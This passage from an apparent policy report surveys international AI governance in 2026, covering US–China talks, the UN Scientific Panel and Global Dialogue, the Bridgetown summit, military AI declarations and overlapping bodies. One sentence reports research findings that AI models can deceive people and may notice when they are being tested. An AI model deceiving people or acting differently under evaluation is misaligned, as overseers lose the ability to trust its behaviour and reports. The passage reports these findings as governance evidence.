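The differences he has in mind also appear in the dialogues. American participants tend to worry about cyber weaknesses and loss of control over AI, while the Chinese side has been more concerned with the stability of its political system and with making its own hardware. Shanahan said that as the technology has advanced, Chinese participants have come to consider AI too important not to discuss, though they still see their country as behind. Sacks hears a sense of "shared vulnerability" on both sides.

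This common ground did not help much when a proposal came from outside the dialogues. In September 2026 American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and the reaction in China was negative. The proposal may have looked like an attempt by the leading firms to keep their lead. Sacks thought the two governments could help most by signaling at a high level that they needed to work together on AI safety and on cyber and biological risks.

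The presidents gave roughly that signal a week later in Washington. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The experts now have the political cover that Kennedy said they needed. They can be most useful by working on what the presidents left out, such as a list of incidents that would justify an alert or a definition of human involvement that both militaries could accept.

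## The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue

The American and Chinese presidents made their agreements on AI without the other 191 UN members. All 193 can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual conference that also admits companies, universities and civil-society groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate UN body, supplies the conference with evidence. An expert group proposed both the panel and the conference, and the UN has published enough working papers to show which parts of the proposals governments kept and which they changed.

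### From expert proposals to resolution 79/325

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. They included Yi Zeng and Jaan Tallinn, who have also taken part in unofficial meetings on AI safety. The Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven proposals.

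| Proposal | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Exists under resolution 79/325 |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Exists under the same resolution, but meets once a year |
| Network for building AI capacity | Guterres announced it in July 2026 |
| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal |
| Exchange on technical standards | Not in the resolution; ITU and other bodies continue their own work |
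| Global framework for AI data | Not in the resolution; open data is a topic for discussion |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | No separate office; the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies runs the Panel's secretariat |

Governments created the two bodies that cost them little and imposed no obligations on them. The fund would have needed their money, and the data framework would have needed their agreement on rules. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres was still asking for the fund in November 2026, when the capacity network had 27 centres in five regions. The Advisory Body had also considered proposing an international AI agency but decided against it, so governments never had to decide on one.

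According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue, the Body recommended a policy dialogue, and governments acted on the recommendation in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital co-operation that they adopted in September 2024. The dates don't quite fit this account, because the Body published its final report on 19 September, three days before governments adopted the Compact, when diplomats had been negotiating the text for months. If the experts influenced it, they probably did so through their interim report of December 2023, or through Guterres's own staff, who supported both the Body and the negotiations. Amandeep Singh Gill, his technology envoy, sat on the Body and now co-ordinates the Panel's secretariat. This is a well-documented case of ideas passing from experts to governments, but conditions were favourable, because Guterres commissioned the advice and also had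 staff in a position to promote it.

The Compact promised the two bodies, but governments still had to agree on how they would work. They began consultations in January 2025. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, outside organisations could comment for three weeks in February, and diplomats went through the first full draft five times between 1 April and 12 May. The General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The United States let it pass, although that same morning it cast the only vote against a text on co-operation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

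Governments tightened the exclusion of military matters over successive drafts. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) only described the Compact as an agreement about the non-military domain. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself. By 17 July, the draft also limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, and the resolution kept this wording. As a result, the Panel's scientists cannot assess autonomous weapons, and the Dialogue cannot take up the military decisions that Trump and Xi reportedly discussed in Shenzhen. The drafts do not identify the governments that wanted the change.

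### Choosing forty scientists

The Panel has 40 unpaid members, whose three-year term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Guterres issued an open call and received more than 2,600 candidates. ITU, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. On 4 February 2026 he put forward 40 names for the 40 seats, so the Assembly could accept or refuse his list but had no extra candidates to choose from.

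The General Assembly had created the Panel by consensus, but it had to vote on the members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that, in speeches, the European Union and the United Kingdom stressed scientific independence, China wanted the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries. Ukraine supported the Panel but worried that Russia's nominee might have a conflict of interest.

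The panel's members come from all five of the UN's regional groups and from universities, companies and governments. They include two Americans, two Chinese, an Iranian and an Israeli. Each has promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government. This promise is hard to enforce on members who return to government jobs, but it gives members a formal reason to refuse instructions.

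The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio had worked on the International AI Safety Report. Ressa, a Filipino journalist, is known for her work on disinformation. The safety report's narrower 2026 edition treats disinformation mainly as a form of misuse.

### The preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and had until the Dialogue in July to produce a report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July, the Panel warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded risk thresholds, but they had set the thresholds themselves and no outsider verified them. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lacked the expertise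 to assess the most capable models.

Much of the report concerns problems that rarely reach the AI summits. One example is machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, which has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The report also describes how the effects of AI can differ between countries. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel treats this as evidence that institutions matter, but the results come from separate studies, and differences in method may explain part of the gap.

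The bibliography shows signs of haste, with separate entries for the same edition of the International AI Safety Report and several other works listed more than once. The members describe their conclusions as a broad consensus and do not expect any member to endorse every point. Unlike Bengio's writers, they do not give a general explanation of how they recorded objections, so readers cannot tell who disagreed with what.

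The Assembly asked the Panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the members mostly kept to that, though one passage comes close to a recommendation. In it they list the forums where governments, developers and scientists already talk, including the four AI summits, the network of safety institutes and the OECD's partnership, and call each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". They then describe a platform at the United Nations as a promising option for a continuous dialogue. They may be right, but they have a stake in this conclusion because the UN appointed them and provides their staff.

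The Panel had nine rapporteurs from UN bodies such as ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office, several of which run their own AI programmes. Three editors from the United Nations University reported to the Panel on content and to their university on administration, an arrangement meant to protect the scientists' independence. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, provided the funding. The Panel's mandate runs until 2029, but its work depends on voluntary contributions.

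### How the Panel differs from the International AI Safety Report

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the countries at Bletchley Park; no fixed term | From the General Assembly; members serve until 2029 |
| Authors | Writers whom the chair appoints | The 40 members |
| Role of governments | 29 countries nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The Assembly appoints the members |
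| Final say on the text | The chair | The Panel |
| Scope | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, outside the military |
| Secretariat | Mainly the British government | The United Nations |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Governments influence the safety report and the UN panel's report at different stages. Their nominees can ask for changes to drafts of the safety report, while at the UN governments approve the authors and then have no formal power over the text. The UN procedure makes it harder for a government to soften a finding but easier to exclude a scientist in advance. It also gives officials less occasion to study the evidence, because no adviser from their ministry has to read a draft.

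The two bodies share people as well as a chair. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both members of the UN Panel, were senior advisers on the safety report, and Balaraman Ravindran held India's seat on its advisory panel. The Panel's main message is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", since by the time they have good evidence about a risk it may be too late to act. Bengio and his colleagues used that phrase in the safety report's 2025 edition, and the UN Panel cites the 2026 edition for it. Together with the shared chair, this is clear evidence that the idea passed from the report to the Panel. Both texts come from experts, however, and the phrase had yet to appear in a government decision.

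On advanced AI, the Panel repeats many of the safety report's conclusions, including that models can deceive people and may notice when they are being tested. The Panel could hardly have done new work on these subjects in three months, so it cites the safety report, which had more than 100 contributors and could go into more detail. The Panel adds material on languages, jobs, health, education and children that the safety report omits or treats briefly, and it addresses the many countries that have no adviser on the safety report. The two reports overlap somewhat, but little effort has been wasted so far. That may change when the Panel publishes its first full report in 2027, because both groups will need many of the same specialists.

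### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met at Palexpo in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. By either count, the Dialogue was far more inclusive than any of the AI summits.

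The preparation was also broad, with organisers receiving 1,532 written submissions over eight months. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Tanner and colleagues noted that governments put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference is easy to understand, because few governments have a developer of advanced AI to supervise, but most have schools, hospitals and firms that lack computing power and trained staff.

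The organisers grouped the discussions into four themes: opportunities, gaps in capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. One government representative and one non-governmental representative co-chaired each theme. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the Dialogue as a whole.

In their summary, López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence". Participants agreed that AI has great promise if countries build capacity as well as gain access, that gaps in infrastructure and skills need sustained investment, that human rights and especially children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. Three of these points match themes of the conference. The remaining theme, safety, has no point of its own, although most non-governmental respondents had ranked it first. The summary records the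 co-chairs' own observations and governments did not negotiate it, so the co-chairs could have included safety without anyone's approval.

The United States took little part in the Dialogue, and Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, describe it as outside the process or at its edge. They think the UN should not rebuild its process around American preferences, but doubt that it can do without a state whose policies shape those of many smaller countries. The low level of American representation also limited what safety talks in Geneva could achieve, because the officials with the most influence over the leading companies were absent.

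### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

The last working session on 7 July was a 90-minute plenary called "Dialogue of Dialogues". It was meant to compare what participants had heard in Geneva with the work of other forums and find where these complement one another. The panellists agreed that the UN's universal membership gives it a special role in making these efforts coherent, but they did not divide the work among the forums.

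The UN has a similar problem among its own agencies. Earlier the same day, ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme launched an enlarged online directory of the organisation's AI projects. The UNESCO speaker reported that 66 UN bodies had 623 projects to build AI capacity, and that only 87 involved more than one body. These figures come from the automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The directory helps a ministry find the right agency, but it does not stop two agencies from offering the same course.

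A panellist in that session urged the Dialogue to learn from two decades of internet governance and to choose a few priorities with help from the communities most at risk. ITU had held its own AI governance dialogue in Geneva in July 2025 and had suggested that the co-chairs' summary, "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", could serve as input for the UN's first meeting. Both documents stress inclusion, but so do most UN texts on AI, and ITU was part of the Dialogue's secretariat.

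### No private capacity

The Global Dialogue was open to UN member states and observers, international organisations, and accredited representatives of companies, universities and civil-society groups, but nobody could attend solely in a personal capacity. These rules appear in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, a notice from CADE, a project that helps civil society follow digital policy.

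This is nearly the reverse of Track 1.5, where officials can speak for themselves. In Geneva they spoke for their ministries, from a list of speakers and on a public webcast. The rule makes clear whom each speaker represents and prevents lobbyists from posing as independent experts. But officials have little reason to test ideas that their governments have not approved, and retired ministers without an organisation, who are often the most useful people at Track 2 meetings, cannot register.

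The UN requires Panel members to serve in a personal capacity and reserves that role for them. This separates scientists from officials, while Track 1.5 dialogues deliberately mix the two groups. More than 30 Panel members planned to be in Geneva, so scientists and officials could meet there, but mostly outside the formal sessions.

Other organisations filled part of the gap. On 5 February 2026, the day after Guterres named his candidates for the Panel, the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, held a two-hour meeting in New York for ambassadors, UN officials, experts and company staff. The foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports the discussion without attributing individual remarks, much as a Track 1.5 organiser would. Participants wanted a small core of writers for the Panel and a selective agenda for the Dialogue, and the Dialogue's co-chairs stressed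 that it should avoid plenaries made up of speeches. The July programme nevertheless kept to the UN's usual format, with long sessions of government statements.

Jihoon Cha, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, co-hosted the meeting. In October the President of the General Assembly appointed him co-chair of the 2027 Dialogue. He can now act on what he heard in February, though he was already an ambassador and the meeting was probably not the reason for his appointment.

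### What civil society thought was missing

Aneja and Gupta credit the Dialogue with bringing complaints long familiar to campaigners into a meeting of governments, and with asking participants what it could add to existing forums. But they argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms thoroughly, and that another discussion does little to stop them. The UN cannot turn what people say at the Dialogue into enforceable commitments.

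They also object to the agenda's assumption that more access to AI is always good for poorer countries. They argue that discussions of how to spread the technology leave little room to ask whether it works in a development project or who profits from it. In their view, both the Dialogue and the Panel named harms without clearly identifying the companies and governments responsible. Their complaint that warfare was largely missing is really about the resolution, because diplomats had excluded the subject a year earlier.

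For the next session, Aneja and Gupta propose:

- a formal way for evidence from affected communities to shape the agenda;
- compulsory disclosure by companies and enforceable red lines on harms that nobody seriously disputes;
- permanent regional meetings with their own budgets.

The regional meetings would be the easiest of these to arrange, because the organisers already hold regional consultations. Enforceable duties would require a different kind of body. The UN designed the Dialogue without negotiations so that every country could take part on an equal footing. Governments that came on those terms might stay away if its conclusions could bind them.

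The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that 180 people from civil society, universities, governments and the UN met separately in Geneva the day after the Dialogue. The Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups and academics, also published *Civil Society Read Out Report*, which asked the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, to recognise particular gaps in their summary. The co-chairs did include human rights and children, but human rights had been a theme from the start, so this does not show that the campaigners changed the co-chairs' minds.

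### Guterres asks for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The UN expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of safety institutes, members of the Scientific Panel and Chinese experts. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, according to *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, a UN News article reposted by Head Topics.

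There Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the closing press conference he more cautiously called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. Independent oversight would be the difficult part, and Guterres has not said who would provide it.

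The Secretary-General supported his appeal by citing the Panel's first report, which he said "shows that AI guardrails are trailing capabilities", according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. The Panel had taken that finding partly from the International AI Safety Report, and it was now part of a formal request to governments. The quotation is good evidence that he used the Panel's report, but he had been calling for global rules on AI since before the Panel existed.

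The states that responded most warmly were already committed to similar ideas. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call, and that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. The IDAIS scientists in Beijing had proposed a similar measure against countries with weak rules. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, was pleased that the summit had heeded the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister had launched the call, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by the time of the summit.

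Mottley wanted governments to regulate, but also insisted that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The safety summit's concluding text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Safety and capacity are more closely linked than the rankings from the Geneva consultations imply. Gill pointed out that rich countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, so a poor country would struggle to use a warning about a dangerous AI system if it received one.

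The United States was less open to Guterres's proposal. Trump had already rejected global control of AI, and in September he had hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. China has said that the UN should have a central role, which is compatible with the proposal but does not commit China to independent oversight of its developers.

The day after the Bridgetown summit, Guterres told the Security Council that states must use the Dialogue and the Panel to agree on common baselines for advanced AI, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards these require. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports the speech, in which he also warned against putting AI into nuclear command systems and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. His plan fits poorly with the design of both bodies, because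 the Panel may not recommend policy, the Dialogue does not negotiate, and neither may address the military subjects that took up much of his speech.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about seven weeks before the AI summit in Geneva. Cha and Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, will co-chair it. It will receive the Panel's next annual report and, under the present rules, end with another co-chairs' summary. The UN calls the Dialogue a recurring annual event, but only the New York session has a date, and governments will review the whole Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. To produce a framework by November 2027, governments would have to authorise a separate negotiation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. He has promised to recommend the subject to his successor,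 whom the UN had not yet chosen when he spoke.

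## Fragmented or becoming institutions: the arrangement as a whole

If governments start to negotiate the framework that Guterres asked for, they will add another process to the AI summits, the safety report, the institutes' network, GPAI, the talks between Washington and Beijing and the two UN bodies, which have all grown separately. Some of these may become lasting institutions, but they could still duplicate one another or leave out the same countries, so their durability and membership need separate attention.

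### How far each body has become an institution

The table applies the six tests of institutionalisation to the six cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | Mandate | Membership rules | Calendar | Secretariat | Follow-up duty | Survived a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | No charter | No: host invites | Partly: hosts known to 2028 | No | No | Yes: four hosts so far |
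| Safety report | Partly: Bletchley commission, no fixed term | Yes: one adviser per country | Partly: no date for a third edition | Partly: mainly British staff | No | Yes: new British government, American departure |
| Institutes' network | Partly: mission statement | Partly: same ten members since 2024 | Partly: meets alongside other conferences | Partly: Britain co-ordinates | No | Yes: new American government |
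| GPAI | Yes | Yes: countries join formally | Yes: standing council and work programme | Yes: OECD staff | Partly: staff report to ministers | Yes: running since 2020 |
| US–China dialogue | Partly: presidents' announcement | Yes: the two governments | No: "regular", but no date | No | No | Untested |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Yes: General Assembly resolution | Yes | Partly: next Dialogue in May 2027, none dated after it | Yes: UN staff | Partly: the Panel reports yearly | Untested |

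GPAI passes five tests outright. The summits pass only one, surviving changes of host, and they pass it partly through luck, because each host so far has found a successor willing to take on the cost.

No body fully passes the follow-up test. GPAI comes closest, since OECD staff update its ministers on the work programme, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs Summary Statement 2026* (2026). These updates cover what GPAI has done, but not whether member governments have kept their summit promises. The UN Panel has to report every year, but governments don't have to report what they did with its findings.

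The summits had the least structure of these bodies but produced the most demanding promises. In Seoul, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by a fixed date, and ministers planned common thresholds for severe risk. Neither GPAI nor the UN Dialogue has asked its members for anything as specific. Governments may be more willing to give a body staff and a mandate when it cannot ask much of them. Or the early summits may have won demanding promises simply because they were new and leaders were paying attention, in which case the promises would have become vaguer even with a secretariat. Six cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

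### Military AI and China's new organisation

Diplomats kept military AI out of the UN Panel and Dialogue, and the AI summits have likewise dealt with civilian uses. A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military AI. The first three took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. In REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the signatories declared it was time to start putting the principles of the two earlier texts into practice.

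According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, the new text contains 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing. Governments would also share information on how they oversee such systems, "where consistent with national security". Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed the text that week. Three weeks later RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 signatories, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul text and more than 50 for the Hague text. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since listed 45 in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

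Neither the United States nor China is on that list, and RSIS points out that every earlier REAIM text had the support of at least one of them. It considers a fourth summit uncertain. REAIM had some of the expert continuity that the AI summits lack, because the UN's disarmament research institute advised successive hosts (UNIDIR, 2026), but that advice was not enough to keep the American government's support.

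Two weeks after A Coruña, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The comparison with A Coruña is only weak evidence that governments sign texts that require nothing of them, because the REAIM text was not binding either and military AI is a more sensitive subject than anything in the New Delhi declaration.

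China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025, is the other newcomer. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement there, and Guterres attended the ceremony. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) reports that China plans 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in Southeast Asia, Africa and other regions, and wider access to its weather-warning platform.

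Ten of the 29 signatories were African and twelve were Asian, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), although speakers at the July 2026 forum remarked that few African countries had joined. No member of the G7 or the EU signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Nine more countries have since signed. Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania were among those that did so on 31 July, according to Fudan University.

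WAICO may soon have more structure on paper than any of the six cases, because it has a treaty and a headquarters, but it is still getting started. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reported that on 9 November a Chinese spokesman said China had been the first of the 38 founding members to ratify the agreement and would push to get the organisation running. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

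The members have also held a first meeting in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and urged the others to counter the military use of AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. So far the firmest promises, on training and access, come from China rather than from the members collectively.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, for chip and AI supply chains. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and that the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement there in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. Several participants in the July forum feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would make AI governance look like a contest between two blocs.

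Some members disagree. Indonesia's co-ordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, told reporters that the two were "not necessarily at odds", and Kazakhstan has joined both. In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The American government rejects global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to accept.

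### Eight states and seven groups

A sample of eight states gives a rough measure of how far these memberships overlap. It includes the two leading AI powers, three countries that have hosted AI summits, two countries from regions with few seats in these bodies, and Singapore, which organises tests and expert meetings. The table shows which of them signed the Bletchley Declaration and the 2026 REAIM text, and which belong to each of five groups. It omits the UN Dialogue, which every state can attend, and the bilateral American–Chinese dialogue.

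| State | Bletchley Declaration | Safety report panel (2026) | Institutes' network | GPAI | REAIM 2026 | WAICO | Pax Silica | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | 4 |
| China | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – | 3 |
| United Kingdom | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | 6 |
| France | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 5 |
| India | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | 4 |
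| Singapore | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | 6 |
| Kenya | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 5 |
| Brazil | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 37 |

The Bletchley column follows the list in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo. The WAICO and Pax Silica columns follow Starr's lists. France has no mark for Pax Silica because the EU joined but France itself did not.

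The eight states hold 37 of 56 possible places, or about two thirds. The average pair shares just over three of the seven columns. Britain and Singapore share six, while the United States and China share only the Bletchley Declaration, which dates from 2023 and has no staff or meetings of its own. Adding the New Delhi declaration would raise their total to two. Apart from the UN and their own dialogue, the two countries that matter most for advanced AI share no standing body in the table. China sits on the safety report's panel, which the United States has left, and the United States belongs to the institutes' network and GPAI, which China has not joined.

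This pattern most hinders work on worldwide thresholds and military AI. Chinese, Indian and Brazilian institutes do not take part in the network's joint tests, so any common method the network develops will need their agreement before it can support a worldwide threshold. The United States, China, India and Brazil all stayed out of the latest REAIM text on military AI. The main alternative is whatever Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen, which covers two countries and has no published text.

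A few states could connect the groups. Kenya is the only one of the eight in both WAICO and the institutes' network, and Brazil is the only one in both WAICO and GPAI. Kenyan testers could, for instance, show WAICO members how the network runs its tests in Kiswahili, but it is unclear whether Kenya has the staff to work in both groups.

The count gives every seat equal weight, which overstates some members' involvement. The United States is still marked as a member of the institutes' network, although it did not take part in the largest joint test. Signing a document also takes less effort than being a member. Including the Paris Call of November 2026 would add marks for Britain and France, and perhaps for others, since its list of signatories was still growing later that month.

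### The dispute over scattered bodies

The best-known discussion of fragmentation predates the summits. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared AI with older fields of international co-operation. Several bodies working on one subject repeat one another's work, and countries with few diplomats find it hardest to attend them all. A single body would have more political weight. Separate bodies also allow forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body has the rules it likes best.

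The July 2026 calendar supports the complaint about cost. In Geneva, ITU's AI for Good summit opened on the second day of the UN Dialogue, and a UN forum on the information society overlapped with both. A week after these ended, the World AI Conference began in Shanghai, and ministers from Asian and Pacific economies met there on digital policy and AI from 23 July. A government that sent its only two AI specialists to all these meetings would have had them travelling for most of the month.

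That same month, several organizations duplicated work on AI testing. The institutes' network finished its guidance on automated testing in Seoul. In Geneva, ITU held a workshop on its own benchmarking work, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative to pool testing resources from around the world. Four months later, the signatories of the Paris Call promised another common framework, though they planned to rely on the network. Having several tests can be useful because independent teams catch one another's errors, as the network's first pilot showed. But the teams in the pilot did this by exchanging code and transcripts, and the Chinese initiative and the network have no such exchange.

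Forum shopping is harder to demonstrate. Since 2025 the American government has left the safety report's panel, refused the Paris declaration of 2025 and the Paris Call, signed a New Delhi text made up of voluntary projects, and set up Pax Silica. It seems to be choosing the forums that impose the fewest obligations. But a government this opposed to outside oversight would probably reject oversight by a single central body too. Without American consent, such a body could do little about the American companies that build many of the leading models.

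Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned that a central body could be slow and hard to reform, that strict rules would put countries off joining, and that a badly designed central body might be worse than several scattered ones. Forum shopping can even help when it lets governments escape a deadlocked body. They expected fragmentation to continue and wanted people to watch whether the scattered bodies were organising themselves or failing to do the job.

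Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, are more comfortable with many bodies. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that no single institution is likely to govern AI, because the subject is too broad and governments differ too much. Assessing the science, setting standards, managing security threats and sharing the benefits call for different members and skills. They say governments should therefore expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, and try to make its parts work together.

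Recent events support part of this argument. When the United States withdrew from the safety report's panel, two American scientists were about to join the UN Panel. China does not take part in the institutes' network, but its scientists comment on the safety report. Unofficial dialogues continued while the American and Chinese governments were not talking about AI. With a single organisation, a quarrel between its largest members might have left no such alternatives.

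The links between the bodies are less solid, and many of them are personal. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN Panel, has signed several IDAIS statements and helped to write the Oxford memo on the summits. Yi Zeng sat on the safety report's panel and on Guterres's advisory body, and co-wrote the memo. Such experts carry findings between bodies whose member governments rarely meet, and the best example is the UN Panel's borrowing from the safety report. These links make the arrangement more coherent than it looks from the membership table, but they depend on a small group of experts who hold their posts for a few years and whom no one has asked to co-ordinate anything.

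The scattered bodies have organised themselves fairly well in science, partly in testing, and hardly at all in decision-making. In 2026 several governments and groups of governments were working on ways to share information about AI incidents. The United States and China announced a channel, the signatories of the Paris Call considered a mechanism, and the OECD already had a classification of incidents that officials were trying to promote. Participants in the July forum warned that different methods could make incident reports impossible to compare, and noted that New York and California had co-ordinated their definitions. No one had co-ordinated definitions across the international schemes.

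### A distinct purpose for the summits

If a central body is out of reach, the remaining option is to make the existing ones fit together better. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) from shortly before the Paris summit, starts with competition for leaders' time. Ministers and company heads already had the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum, ITU's summit and meetings at GPAI and UNESCO to attend. The essay argues that the most senior people would stop coming to the AI summits unless they offered something different.

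Velasco thinks a broad agenda weakens the summits because leaders cannot engage seriously with five subjects in two days, and because each new host finds it harder to build on the previous summit as unrelated promises accumulate. She recommended that the summits concentrate on advanced AI, give companies and civil society a real role, and plan their agendas closely with the safety institutes. No other major forum concentrated on advanced AI, and most of the results of the first two summits were about it.

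Senior people came to the New Delhi summit despite its broad agenda. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared on stage together, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Velasco's prediction about attendance therefore looks too pessimistic. Her point about attention holds up better, because company heads had good reasons to attend that had nothing to do with severe risk. American technology companies announced a series of new deals in New Delhi, and India was looking for more than $200 billion of investment over two years.

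Her third recommendation is less convincing now. The British and American institutes have since changed their priorities, and an agenda built around the institutes would tie the summits to a group that excludes both China and the next host.

### The Oxford memo

Velasco and colleagues turned the idea of a distinct purpose into a detailed design in their memo of early 2025, before the Paris summit. The 30 contributors included Bengio, Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, staff of Google DeepMind, several Chinese specialists, and Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's preparations for Bletchley. Organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop on the memo. It was therefore an unofficial text informed by people who had worked on the official process. Not every contributor agreed with every recommendation.

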